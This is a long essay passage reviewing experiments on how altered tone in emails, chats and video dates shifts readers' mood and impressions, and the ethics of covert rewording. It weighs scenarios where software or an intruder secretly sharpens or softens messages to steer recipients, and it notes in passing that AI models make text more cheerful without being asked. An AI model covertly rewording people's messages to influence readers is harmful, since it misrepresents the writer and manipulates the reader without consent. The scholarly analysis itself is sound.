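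Some of the emails looked harmless. One asked why there had been no update and added, "No news is good news hopefully!" The recipient took this as an accusation. The proportion of emotional words in an email did not correlate significantly with how negative its recipient found it.

The gap could have come from how the researchers collected the emails, even if people have no general bias. They asked only for messages that people had taken badly, which would include many innocent emails that someone had misread and none that someone had read too kindly. The outside raters also lacked background that the recipients had. One email announced that staff had to work at least two Sundays a month. Its recipient went to church regularly, and her boss knew this, so she had good reason to find the email more negative than a stranger would.

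Butts and colleagues' 186 messages are a fairer sample because participants weren't looking for offensive ones, though they may have withheld the worst. Recipients and scholars agreed moderately about tone (*r* = .45), and most closely on the strongly emotional messages. These results fit the idea that readers supply much of the tone themselves, but they don't show that readers lean toward negative interpretations.

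Neither study compared readers' impressions with what the writers had meant, which is what Byron's hypotheses are about. Sillars and Zorn cite experiments that come closer. In one, people recognised sarcasm and emotion less accurately in email than in speech, and overestimated how well they had conveyed and understood them. In another, a single negative element made readers think worse of the writer's attitude even when the message included a smiling emoticon. Adding a curt phrase to Dana's email may therefore affect Sam's impression of Dana's feelings more than adding a friendly one would.

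### The Facebook experiment

In the largest experiment on emotional text, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw for a week in January 2012. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The study later drew criticism over consent, including an expression of concern from Verma, the journal's editor.

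Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of their friends' posts. For some users, the software hid some posts that contained at least one positive word, and for others, some that contained at least one negative word. Depending on the user, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the feed loaded. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random, so that seeing fewer posts couldn't explain the results. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

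| What Facebook hid | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive posts | −0.1 percentage points (*d* = 0.02) | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative posts | +0.06 percentage points (*d* = 0.008) | −0.07 percentage points (*d* = 0.02) |

The largest effect amounts to one fewer positive word in every thousand. The paper gives *d* = 0.001 for the rise in negative words, but its test statistic implies about 0.01, so 0.001 is probably a misprint. Yarkoni, in *In defense of Facebook*, compared an effect of 0.02 to making American men a twentieth of an inch taller on average. Kramer and colleagues had already argued that tiny effects add up on a network as large as Facebook, where they could mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

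The researchers never asked users how they felt, though people often cite this as an experiment on mood. Yarkoni pointed out that people might change what they post without feeling any different. For example, someone about to post about a happy day at the beach may hold back out of tact after seeing that an acquaintance's father has died.

The effect on mood could also have been larger than 0.02, because counting words is a very noisy way to measure mood. If 0.1 percentage points is 0.02 standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, roughly the average share of positive words. Users who posted wrote only about 200 words each that week, so a single very positive sentence could change someone's score considerably. That noise makes the standard deviation larger and *d* smaller for the same change in mood.

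Facebook also hid some posts without rewording the rest, so a user who missed a friend's holiday photos lost news as well as something cheerful. The experiment didn't touch direct messages, and probably few of the posts were addressed to the user personally. Sam has to answer Dana's message by Thursday, whereas he could scroll past a gloomy post on Facebook.

### What the numbers mean on a mood scale

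The table gives these effect sizes in points on a mood scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the earlier example. This is realistic because ratings of Velten statements had standard deviations of about 1.3 to 1.5 on a nine-point scale.

| What people experienced | Effect size | Shift in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Facebook feed with fewer emotional posts (measured in words, not mood) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
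| A happy film clip, watched online | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| A 15-minute text chat with someone in a bad mood | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Feedback in a mock job interview | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| The average procedure for inducing positive feelings | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| The average procedure for inducing any feeling | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| The average procedure for inducing negative feelings | 1.59 | 2.4 |

The results are only roughly comparable, because some studies compared separate groups and others compared the same people before and after reading. Even so, the effects vary widely in size. A shift of 2 points would move someone from the middle of a seven-point scale most of the way to the bottom, while a shift of 0.03 would be too small to notice.

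The Facebook figure (0.02) describes how hiding other people's posts affected the words a user wrote that week. The laboratory figure (1.32) describes the effect of strong material, often with an instruction to feel something. Averaging them would be meaningless because they measure different things, and neither estimates what one edited email would do.

Butts and colleagues' results allow a better but still rough estimate. Suppose the sharpened email seems half a point more negative to Sam, on their five-point scale, than Dana's original would have. If the link between tone and anger were entirely causal, he would feel about 0.15 points angrier, or *d* = 0.2. Using the scholars' ratings of tone instead of the recipients' gives a *d* of about 0.13. On the mood scale above, these effects would be shifts of 0.3 and 0.2 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because harsher messages in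 that study also tended to contain worse news.

An average would also hide large differences between readers. Most people might feel nothing, while someone who already feared losing their job might worry about the words "I need them" all evening.

### How long the effect lasts, and what repetition adds

A small effect could still matter if it lasted or built up. Researchers have paid little attention to how long induced moods last, according to *Persistence of Induced Moods as Assessed by Psychophysiological Measures*. In the paper's experiment, people watched film clips and then did a computer task. Those who had seen negative clips frowned more during the task than those who had seen positive ones, and still felt worse after it. Differences in how calm or agitated people were did not last.

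The effect of watching five minutes of *Sophie's Choice* faded quickly. Right after the film, the saddened students scored 1.37 points higher than the control group on negative feelings. After the chat, the gap was only 0.40 points, even though the researchers had tried to sustain the mood with sad music and very difficult anagrams. This suggests that a curt email probably won't keep Sam in a bad mood all day unless he keeps thinking about it.

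Whether repeated emails add up then depends on how quickly the next one arrives. Suppose each sharpened email lowers Sam's mood by *e* standard deviations, and a fraction *r* of that effect remains when he reads the next one. After many emails, his mood just after reading one would be lower by

$$\frac{e}{1-r}$$

If *e* is 0.05 and the effect halves every hour (both figures are invented for illustration), one sharpened email a day leaves the effect at 0.05, because nothing carries over to the next day. With one email an hour, *r* is 0.5 and the effect doubles to 0.10. With one every 15 minutes, *r* is about 0.84 and the effect reaches about 0.31.

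Few people get an email from the same colleague every 15 minutes, so software that altered only Dana's messages couldn't keep Sam's mood down this way. Software that altered all his incoming mail perhaps could, but the calculation assumes that he never gets used to curt emails. If every email is curt, he may come to see that as normal and react less to each one. He might also wonder why all his colleagues had become rude at the same time.

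Sam's judgement of Dana may last longer than his mood. He could be in a good mood by lunchtime and still remember that she was short with him.

### An experiment that would measure it

A proper test would need the same message in several tones, sent between people who know each other. Pairs of colleagues could agree that software might change the tone of some of their emails over the next month, without knowing which ones. For each email, the software would randomly deliver the original, a softened version or a sharpened version. Independent judges would check that the facts, requests and deadlines stayed the same.

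Participants would answer questions about their mood on their phones several times a day, sometimes soon after reading an email and sometimes not, so that they would be less likely to connect the questions with the emails. Their answers an hour or two after an email would show how quickly any effect faded. The researchers should also record how negative participants found each email, because the study can't measure the effect of tone if nobody perceives the edits as changing it.

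If each reader saw only one email, the experiment would need about 390 readers per version to detect an effect of *d* = 0.2 with 80% probability, and about 39,000 to detect an effect of 0.02. Following the same people for a month would require far fewer people. In Butts and colleagues' study, 74% of the variation in anger was between different messages to the same person, so each new email provides much new information. With 100 people who each reported their mood after 40 emails, half original and half sharpened, researchers could probably detect an effect of about 0.1.

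The main weakness would be that participants, having agreed to take part, would know that software might be altering their email. They might blame it for every sharp message, which would make the effect look smaller than it would be for Sam, who suspects nothing. The researchers could estimate how much this matters by asking participants, after some emails, whether they thought the software had changed the wording.

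## Whether altered mood or tone changes judgement and behaviour

Suppose Sam reads the sharpened version of Dana's email about the March report, then has to find her missing figures and rate a candidate for an unrelated post. If the email has put him in a bad mood, he may be harder on the candidate as well as on Dana. If it has only convinced him that Dana is annoyed, the candidate's rating shouldn't change. Psychologists have mostly tested the effects of mood with strong laboratory procedures, while studies of messages have mostly asked people what they think of the sender.

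### What the two routes predict

The mood route and the inference route often lead to the same result, but their predictions differ in several situations:

| Situation | Mood route | Inference route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sam judges something unrelated to Dana | His judgement shifts too | No change |
| His mood has recovered by the next day | The effect has gone | He still thinks Dana was annoyed |
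| He reads the email and feels nothing | No effect | He may still think less of her |
| The software makes the email friendlier | He judges things more kindly | It depends on what he thinks the friendliness means |

The last row matters because friendlier wording can backfire. In Sharevski and colleagues' politeness study, most participants thought a more polite email came from a more distant colleague. A change in mood can't easily explain that, since a courteous email probably didn't make them feel worse.

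Sam might also conclude that Dana is annoyed and feel bad as a result, which would involve both routes. Or he might resent her without being in a bad mood generally. If an experiment finds only that people like the sender of a friendlier message more, either route could be responsible. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to measure readers' moods or ask about something unrelated to the sender.

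### Feelings as information

The best-known account of how mood affects judgement is the feelings-as-information theory of psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. When people judge something complicated, they often consult their feelings about it. They can't always tell where a feeling came from, so they may mistake a mood they were already in for a reaction to what they are judging. Sam might read the candidate's application while still uneasy about Dana's email and decide that something about the candidate bothers him.

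Schwarz and Clore tested whether mood changes judgement in two experiments, published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In one, 61 undergraduates wrote vivid descriptions of a recent happy or sad event, then rated their happiness and their satisfaction with life as a whole. Those who had described a happy event gave higher ratings. The students were in a soundproof room, and the researchers told some of them that the room tended to make people tense. These students could attribute feeling bad to the room, and describing a sad event did not lower their ratings.

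That result counts against the rival explanation that a bad mood brings sad memories to mind and people then judge their lives by those memories. Schwarz and Clore (2003) later wrote that their procedure had deliberately favoured such theories by having every participant recall an event from their own life. Students who blamed the room had still just written about something sad. If their ratings had depended on those memories, blaming the room should not have raised them.

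In the other experiment, interviewers spoke to 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but the effect of a bad mood again disappeared when the researchers led people to attribute it to something irrelevant, such as the weather. Good moods continued to raise the ratings even when people had another explanation for feeling good, perhaps because people seldom ask why they feel fine.

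If software covertly sharpens Dana's email, the bad mood it causes in Sam is no evidence of what she is like. But he thinks she wrote the email, so he has no reason to discount his mood when he judges her. He is more likely to discount it when he rates the candidate, as long as he realises that the email upset him. A mild mood might distort that rating more than a strong one, because he is less likely to notice it and ask where it came from.

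### When moods should matter most

Joseph Forgas's affect infusion model, which he set out in the 1990s, tries to predict when a mood will affect a judgement. Forgas distinguishes four ways of reaching one:

- **Direct access:** the person retrieves an opinion they already have.
- **Motivated processing:** the person looks for support for a conclusion they want to reach.
- **Heuristic processing:** the person takes a shortcut, such as consulting their feelings.
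- **Substantive processing:** the person thinks the question through, drawing on memories and associations.

Mood should have little influence on the first two, because the answer or the goal is already fixed. It can affect heuristic processing in the way Schwarz and Clore describe, and substantive processing because a bad mood brings negative memories and interpretations to mind more easily. This leads to the surprising prediction that thinking harder about an unusual or difficult question can make a person's mood matter more.

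On this model, the email probably wouldn't change Sam's opinion of Dana much if he has worked with her for years and already knows what he thinks of her. Sending the figures is routine, so the email probably wouldn't affect that much either. It would be more likely to affect his judgement if he had only just met Dana, or if he had to write her annual review that afternoon and spent an hour weighing up examples of her work.

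The model is difficult to test because researchers can't see which kind of processing a person is using. If a mood has no effect on someone's judgement, researchers can always say afterwards that the person must have used direct access. To avoid this, they need to decide in advance which kind of processing each task calls for.

### Failed replications and null results

The weather finding has not held up well. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the life-satisfaction ratings of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day of each interview and found almost no reliable relationship. The original experiment had only 84 participants, divided among several groups, so it could easily have overestimated the effect.

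Data Colada, a blog about research methods, answers two objections to replications that use large surveys. The first is that people in a long survey might attribute their mood to the earlier questions instead of to their lives. Data Colada replies that this could also have happened in the original study, because the interviewers called people hours into a rainy or sunny day, when they had presumably already answered questions from friends, such as how a history class had gone. The second objection is that a more diverse sample makes an effect harder to detect. Data Colada replies that the ratings in the replication should then also be more spread out.

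These failures don't refute the whole theory, because rain may not change most people's moods much. If so, we can learn little from the surveys about how a bad mood would affect their judgements. The soundproof-room experiment used a stronger mood induction, but it had 61 participants split into several small groups, so on its own it is weak support for the theory.

Even a strong mood induction doesn't always change behaviour. After the mock job interview in *What Makes Us Feel Good or Bad*, participants did an information-sampling task, which tests how much evidence people collect before deciding. The interview feedback had clearly changed their moods, but not how they did the task. This fits Forgas's model if the task left little room for feelings to influence decisions, but it also shows that a mood several times stronger than an email is likely to produce can leave a decision unchanged.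 Verheyen and Göritz's short texts also changed people's moods but not their estimates of how likely bad events were.

### An experiment with 16,880 work emails

People who receive a friendlier email may say they would be more likely to answer it. In *CrowdTone* (2017), recruits from an online marketplace rewrote emails to improve their tone. The recipients had not answered 41% of the original emails, but said they would leave only 8% of the improved versions unanswered. The comparison favours the improved versions because it sets what recipients said they would do against what they had done, and saying they would answer an email takes no time.

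The best test of actual behaviour is a field experiment, *Playful AI in Professional Email* (Ben-Zion and Lazebnik, 2026). Over three weeks, 121 employees of six companies sent 16,880 work emails. Each employee wrote some emails without help and had GPT-5 rewrite some in a playful tone and others in a professional tone. The order of the three conditions was random.

The companies worked in software, hardware, services and medical devices in Israel, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine, according to Harel's article in TheMarker Magazine, *מייל של בוט, שנפתח על ידי בוט, שנענה על ידי בוט* (2026). The researchers told GPT-5 to change only the style and tone, and to keep all facts, names, dates and actions. Ben-Zion and Lazebnik point out that being able to do this is one reason language models appeal to researchers, since it is hard to get human writers to vary the tone of thousands of messages without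 changing the substance.

The playful styles included pirate and theatrical medieval English. A pirate email might open with "Ahoy", and a medieval one might say "when the sun rises" instead of "tomorrow morning". Lazebnik got the idea from answering his own email this way in the evenings. He had feared it would do his career some harm, but it seemed to bring him warmer and faster replies.

The rewriting changed the tone as intended. Playful editing raised the emails' positivity score by 0.068 and professional editing lowered it by 0.041. However, neither significantly changed how many emails the recipients opened, how many they answered or how quickly. The comparison of the three conditions did not show the plunge in reply rates that Harel's article says happens when people ask AI to sound professional.

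The senders presumably knew about the rewriting, since using GPT-5 was part of their assignment. Neither the paper's abstract nor Harel's article specifies what the recipients knew. If nobody told them, the rewording was covert toward them, as it is when Dana quietly accepts a suggestion. But a client who gets an email beginning "Ahoy" will notice the tone, whether or not they suspect AI, and may take it as a joke. The playful condition is therefore a poor guide to subtle rewording, and the professional condition is closer to what ordinary writing assistants do.

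### Why the link between positivity and replies is weak evidence

Ben-Zion and Lazebnik nevertheless conclude that AI editing affects recipients through tone. They compared emails from the same sender and found that the more positive ones got more replies. A one-point rise in the positivity score went with 3.32 times the odds of a reply and 2.05 times the odds that the recipient opened the email. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Harel reports that about 14% of the most negative emails got a reply, compared with about 33% of the most positive.

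The argument for an indirect effect multiplies two numbers. One is how much the editing changed positivity. The other is how much positivity is associated with replies, measured on a logarithmic scale:

$$0.068 \times \ln(3.32) \approx 0.082, \qquad e^{0.082} \approx 1.085$$

If the association is entirely causal, playful editing raises the odds of a reply by about 8.5%. If recipients normally answer a quarter of emails, the rate would rise to about 26.6%, or 16 more replies per thousand emails. By the same calculation, professional editing would reduce replies by about nine per thousand. These effects are far smaller than the gap between 14% and 33% because the playful edit moved an average email only about a fifteenth of the way from the most negative emails to the most positive.

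Only the first number comes from the randomised part of the experiment. The researchers chose at random which emails GPT-5 would rewrite, but not how positive each email would be. Comparing emails from the same sender rules out the explanation that cheerful people get more replies, but one person's emails still differ from each other. A sender may write warmly to colleagues she likes, who would answer anyway, and coldly to a supplier who has been ignoring her. An email offering a contract is also more positive than one announcing a new expenses policy, and more likely to need an answer.

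People decide whether to open an email before they read most of it. The subject line and first few words might reveal its tone, but much of the link between positivity and opening probably comes from who sent the email and what it is about. If sender and topic affect opening, they probably affect replying too.

However, the experiment was too small to rule out an indirect effect of this size. With about 5,600 emails per condition and a normal reply rate of 25%, it had only about a 50% chance of detecting a rise to 26.6%, even if every email counts as an independent observation. Its results do make a change of more than about three percentage points unlikely. So this kind of editing may slightly affect whether people reply, but the experiment provides little evidence that it does.

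### Friendly and assertive messages in a negotiation

Tone may affect what people think of a sender even if it has little effect on whether they answer. Hagedorn and Klinger (2026), in *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, tested this with an imaginary negotiation over a bicycle repair. In two experiments, 1,532 people in the UK played the customer and wrote one sentence telling the repair shop how they felt about its offers. An assistant then advised them either to sound friendlier to make a good impression or to sound more assertive to get a better offer. Just under half chose to revise their message.

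Another 408 people took the role of the shop. Each rated ten messages on nine-point scales, without knowing that software might have been involved. No one rated both the original and revised versions of a message, which avoids the main problem with the politeness study. Some of the advice came from an AI model that took the tone of the original message into account, and some from a simpler system that didn't.

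| Advice to the customer | What the shop rated | Original | Revised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound friendly (AI) | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.77 | 4.62 |
| Sound friendly (not AI) | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Sound assertive (AI) | Would make concessions | 5.20 | 4.71 |
| Sound assertive (not AI) | Would make concessions | 5.16 | 4.19 |

Friendlier revisions improved the shop's impression of the customer by a little under *d* = 0.4. Assertive revisions lowered willingness to make concessions by about *d* = 0.3, the opposite of what the assistant had promised, and the drop was larger for messages that sounded more negative. This effect would hurt a customer who followed the advice, but it would help an attacker who wanted to turn two negotiators against each other.

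The assistant's advice was based on earlier research in which anger sometimes won concessions. Hagedorn and Klinger explain the reversal with the theory of emotions as social information, which distinguishes two routes much like the ones here. A seller who reads an angry message may infer that the customer won't accept a bad offer, and so concede. Or the seller may react badly and become less cooperative. According to the theory, the bad reaction is more likely to outweigh the inference when the anger seems inappropriate, or when the seller has little reason to work out what the customer wants. No one in the study had a real bicycle to repair or any money at stake, so the sellers may not have cared whether the customer walked away.

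That explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how appropriate the messages seemed or how the sellers felt. Sellers may have inferred something the theory doesn't emphasise, such as that this customer would be a nuisance whatever they offered.

The writers made the revisions themselves and were not told to keep the content the same. They had also been asked how they felt about the offers, so changing the tone could easily change the content of their answer. For example, a customer who changes "quite pleased" to "disappointed" gives the shop new information about the negotiation. The results show that advice about tone can change how recipients respond, but they may not show that tone alone can.

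### Suggested replies, used and suspected

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) paired up 438 online workers to chat by text about how their platform should handle unfairly rejected work. They randomly gave some participants smart replies, which are short ready-made answers that a user can send with one tap. Participants didn't know whether their partner had smart replies, or whether any particular message was one.

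People who had smart replies could choose whether to use them, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users would be misleading. Agreeable people might use more of them, for example. The researchers got around this by using the random assignment. In its simplest form, the method divides the effect of the partner having smart replies by how much more the partner then used them:

$$b = \frac{\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0}{\bar{S}_1 - \bar{S}_0}$$

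Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average rating that people gave their partner, and $\bar{S}$ is the average share of the partner's messages that were smart replies. The subscript is 1 if the partner had smart replies available and 0 if not.

Smart replies made people rate their partners as more cooperative (*b* = 15.66, p = .018) and feel closer to them (p = .007). The *b* is large because it compares a partner who sends only smart replies with one who sends none. If smart replies make up a tenth of a partner's messages, the expected rise in the cooperation rating is about 1.6 points, on a scale that seems to span 42 points.

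Suspected use had the opposite association. The more people thought their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative they rated them and the less close they felt to them, even after the researchers controlled for actual use. People weren't good at guessing (the correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22), so some partners got lower ratings for something they hadn't done.

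However, the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to be suspicious. Participants made their guesses after the chat, so some might have decided that a machine had been answering because they had found their partner curt or distant. Some experimental evidence suggests that suspicion does harm too. In a study described in USC Marshall's *Quoted*, 1,100 people were shown emails from managers with the AI-written parts highlighted. Light editing did almost no damage, but people thought less of managers whose emails were mostly AI-written. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, suggests that people object less to AI itself than to the sender's apparent lack of effort.

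Smart replies also differ from rewording because they are whole messages, and a positive one often agrees with what the other person has just said. Someone whose partner keeps sending "I like it" has good reason to call that partner cooperative, based on the content as well as the tone, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Smart replies also had some effect on behaviour. When one person used more of them, their partner wrote more positive messages, even after the researchers excluded any smart replies the partner had sent (p = .031).

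A second experiment makes this look less certain. Hohenstein and colleagues gave 291 pairs of people positive smart replies, negative ones, Google's usual ones or none. Conversations with the negative replies were more negative than those with the positive ones (*d* = 0.35), but the differences almost disappeared when the researchers looked only at what people had typed themselves. The smart replies changed the tone of the conversations by adding their own sentences, but seem to have had little effect on what people wrote.

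### Smiles altered during video dates

The most covert experiment on real conversations altered faces rather than words. In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction* (Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024), 31 single people each went on four video dates of four minutes. Software slightly increased or decreased each person's smile in real time, sometimes in the same direction for both people and sometimes in opposite directions. Participants saw their date's altered face but not their own. In the debriefing, the researchers found no sign that anyone had realised what was happening.

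People thought their date liked them more when the software had increased the date's smile (by 0.33 points, p = .01). This is a clear case of the inference route, since participants judged another person's feelings from a signal the software had changed. They didn't rate the altered faces as smiling significantly more, so they seem to have drawn a conclusion from the smiles without being able to report the evidence for it.

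Increasing a date's smile had only a borderline effect on how much participants wanted to see them again (p = .05). Attraction was strongest when the software increased both people's smiles, and clearly stronger than when it increased one and decreased the other (*d* above 0.55). Matching also affected the quality of the conversation, which participants rated higher when the software had decreased both smiles than when it had altered them in opposite directions.

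Participants never saw their own altered faces, so the change to a person's smile could affect that person only through their date's reaction. A covertly reworded email would likewise have to affect Dana through Sam's reply. The experiment gives some evidence that people can be affected this way, at least face to face, where they can react to each other within a fraction of a second.

Men's voices also showed a sign of such a reaction. When a woman's smile was larger, men spoke with higher formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract that smiling tends to raise. Women's voices showed no such change. Other results didn't fit the idea that smiles simply spread from one person to another. The participants' expressions were most closely synchronised when the software had reduced both smiles, which surprised the researchers. Because the study had 31 participants and so many measures, some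 of these findings may be due to chance.

For email, the result about matching is most worth following up. If software softened Dana's messages but not Sam's replies, the two might seem mismatched in tone, and each person could find the exchange slightly uncomfortable. Nobody appears to have tested this with text.

### How much of the effect could come from mood

None of these experiments on messages and smiles reported the recipients' general mood, so mood could have contributed to the results. A rough calculation suggests it can't explain most of the effect on impressions.

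The friendly revisions in the negotiation study made messages seem about 0.9 points more positive on a nine-point scale, or roughly half a point on the five-point scale that Butts and colleagues used for work messages. In their data, a half-point difference was associated with a change in happiness of about 0.23 standard deviations. The shop's impression of the customer improved by about 0.37 standard deviations. For mood to account for all of that, a change of one standard deviation in mood would have to change impressions by about 1.6 standard deviations. That is implausible, because a simple linear relationship between two standardised measurements can't be steeper than one to one. If the true figure were 0.3, as in the earlier invented example, mood would account for only about a fifth of the improvement.

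The calculation combines two very different studies, but it probably overstates the effect through mood. Participants in Butts and colleagues' study were reading real messages from people at work, who could ruin their evenings. A single sentence from an imaginary customer is unlikely to affect anyone's mood as much.

For judgements about the sender, then, the inference route has much better support. A change in tone or expression can make strangers seem friendlier, more cooperative or more interested, typically by a few tenths of a standard deviation. Readers in Röttger and colleagues' study trusted the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs with slightly more money, which is consistent with this, although the AI had also changed the paragraphs' content.

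Only the mood route predicts effects on unrelated judgements, such as Sam's rating of the job candidate. The evidence for those effects is mixed and comes from much stronger mood inductions than an email. A reworded email probably wouldn't lower the candidate's rating unless Sam was already having a terrible day.

Effects on behaviour are harder to find by either route. The negotiation study recorded only what sellers said they would do, and the clearest effects on impressions appeared among people who had never met. In the email experiment, many recipients presumably knew the senders and had work to do, and editing made no detectable difference to whether they replied. Sam will very likely send the figures whichever version he reads. The sharpened email is more likely to affect how he words his reply and how he interprets the next thing Dana sends him.

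## Whose consent is needed, and when rewording is manipulation

Sam will probably send the missing figures whether he gets Dana's email about the March report as she wrote it or in the sharpened version. But if software secretly changed it, both could still object when they found out. Dana could complain that she never wrote "I need them", and Sam could complain that someone had tried to turn him against a colleague. These complaints call for different people's consent.

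### Deception, manipulation and nudging

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. By contrast, people usually know when they are being persuaded with reasons or coerced by having their alternatives taken away.

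On this account, deception is manipulation that works by planting a false belief. For example, someone who wants their partner to clean the house might pretend that a parent is about to visit. A manipulator can also play on a person's guilt or desires without making them believe anything false.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term "nudge" means a deliberate change to the setting in which people make a choice, intended to influence that choice. Susser and colleagues think some nudges are manipulative and others aren't. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it is in plain view and helps people think. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works without people noticing, though its benefits might still justify it. A prompt warning Dana that her email may sound harsh is like the nutrition label. Software that rewords the email after she presses "send"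 doesn't nudge her, because it gives her no choice to make; it influences Sam instead.

An intruder who sharpens the tone of Dana's email both deceives and manipulates Sam, who comes to believe that Dana chose those words and probably that she is annoyed. It is less clear whether an AI model's default warmth manipulates him. Models tend to make text more cheerful even when nobody asks, so Sam could get a false impression without anyone intending to influence him, and on this definition nobody would have manipulated him.

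In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one example, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. Her father is manipulating her, but she can see what he is doing. Klenk proposes that a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Klenk first called this "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* prefers "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested that manipulators were lazy when many of them plan with great care.

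Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the victim happens to discover it. I find this objection weaker than Klenk's opponents find the guilt trip example.

Susser and colleagues write that the attempt to hide the influence is what matters, and that it succeeds only if the target stays unaware. So if Sam catches the intruder, the intruder has tried and failed to manipulate him, which seems the natural description. The guilt trip is harder for them to explain. They suspect that people who openly use guilt are usually trying and failing to hide it, but Janice's father isn't trying to hide anything.

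The two accounts disagree about whether disclosure is enough to end manipulation. Suppose Sam's company tells him that it makes the wording of internal requests harsher to get faster replies. For Susser and colleagues, this isn't manipulation, because the influence is no longer hidden. For Klenk, the company may still be manipulating Sam, because it wants him to hurry and doesn't care whether the harsher wording gives him any reason to.

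### Two separate wrongs

Dana objects that the software attributed to her words she didn't choose, and Sam objects that it steered him by means he couldn't see. *The shallow of your smile* (Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier, 2022) cites an experiment that illustrates hidden steering. Mock patients phoned an emergency medical line, and doctors gave more urgent responses to callers whose voices sounded more dominant. The doctors thought those callers had more urgent medical problems, and didn't attribute their responses to the callers' voices.

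Either wrong can occur without the other. If an intruder alters Dana's email and Sam never opens it, the intruder has misrepresented her without influencing him. Facebook's 2012 experiment, which hid some emotional posts from users' feeds, influenced users without misrepresenting their friends. The posts users saw were in their friends' own words, but users didn't know why they were seeing those posts and not others.

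Only Dana's consent can settle the first complaint. Sam may run a filter on his own inbox, but he can't authorise it to attribute its wording to her when he forwards the email to their manager. Sam can waive the second complaint, but Dana doesn't need his consent if she reads a softened draft and sends it as her own. People choose their words for effect all the time, and she doesn't need his permission to write "please". The person trying to influence him is still the person he thinks it is. His consent matters much more when someone else has chosen the tone.

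### Whether a small effect excuses it

The dispute over the Facebook experiment was largely about whether such a small effect needed consent. The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they created their accounts. Cornell University's ethics board decided that its programme for protecting human subjects did not cover the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

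In the journal's expression of concern, Verma wrote that informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most cases under the Common Rule, the US policy on research with human subjects. The journal requires researchers to follow that policy, but Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to. Verma defended the decision to publish, but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's data collection might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

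Yarkoni thought the outrage was misplaced, since Facebook had removed posts without adding any, and software had always selected what appeared in the feed. Other companies constantly run similar experiments to make money, so Yarkoni thought that attacking one that published its results would only encourage secrecy. Yarkoni also argued that friends, parents and bosses try to influence people every day, and that influence should be judged by whether it serves the person's interests. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, some people think companies responded to the controversy by continuing the experiments but no longer talking about them, though it may also have helped prompt Facebook to create an ethical review process.

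A commenter on Yarkoni's post replied that a general warning about research isn't consent to any particular study, and that nobody knew the effect would be small until the experiment was over. The commenter added that the effect might have been different for someone contemplating suicide. Yarkoni answered that Facebook users already read about deaths and illnesses in ordinary life, and that ethics boards can waive consent when a study adds only minimal risk to the risks of ordinary life.

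*Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* reports that the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, a critic of the experiment, argued that informed consent requires, at a minimum, a description of the research and its foreseeable risks, someone to contact, and a way to opt out without penalty. Hancock, one of the experimenters, thought asking first was unrealistic for online experiments and proposed telling people afterwards.

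Yarkoni's point about size is a good answer to people who said Facebook had made thousands of users miserable, but not to those who objected to being experimented on without being asked. They could make the same objection if the effect had been zero. The point about selection is also weaker for email. A feed has to leave some posts out, but an email program doesn't have to change anyone's words, and hardly anybody expects it to. The posts Facebook hid were still on the friends' own pages, whereas Sam may have no way to see Dana's original.

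Dana's complaint hardly depends on whether the email affects Sam, though it is more serious if the software made her sound cruel than if it added "kind" to "regards". The size of the effect matters more to Sam's complaint. An intruder can try to manipulate him without affecting him, but a claim that the rewording took away his control over his own decisions needs evidence. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy has to be shown empirically. Experiments on tone have found modest effects, which give little support to the claim that one reworded email would deprive Sam of his autonomy.

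### Four cases

| Case | Does it misrepresent the writer? | Does it secretly steer the reader? | Whose consent matters most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A parent filters an abusive ex-partner's messages | Not to the parent, who knows about the filter | No | The parent's |
| A firm softens customers' anger before staff hear or read it | Yes, if staff don't know | Yes, if staff don't know | The staff's |
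| An employer's assistant warms every outgoing email | Yes, unless the employee approves the wording | Yes, if readers think the employee chose the tone | The employee's, and sometimes the reader's |
| A platform secretly calms both sides of a quarrel | Yes, both of them | Yes, both of them | Both people's |

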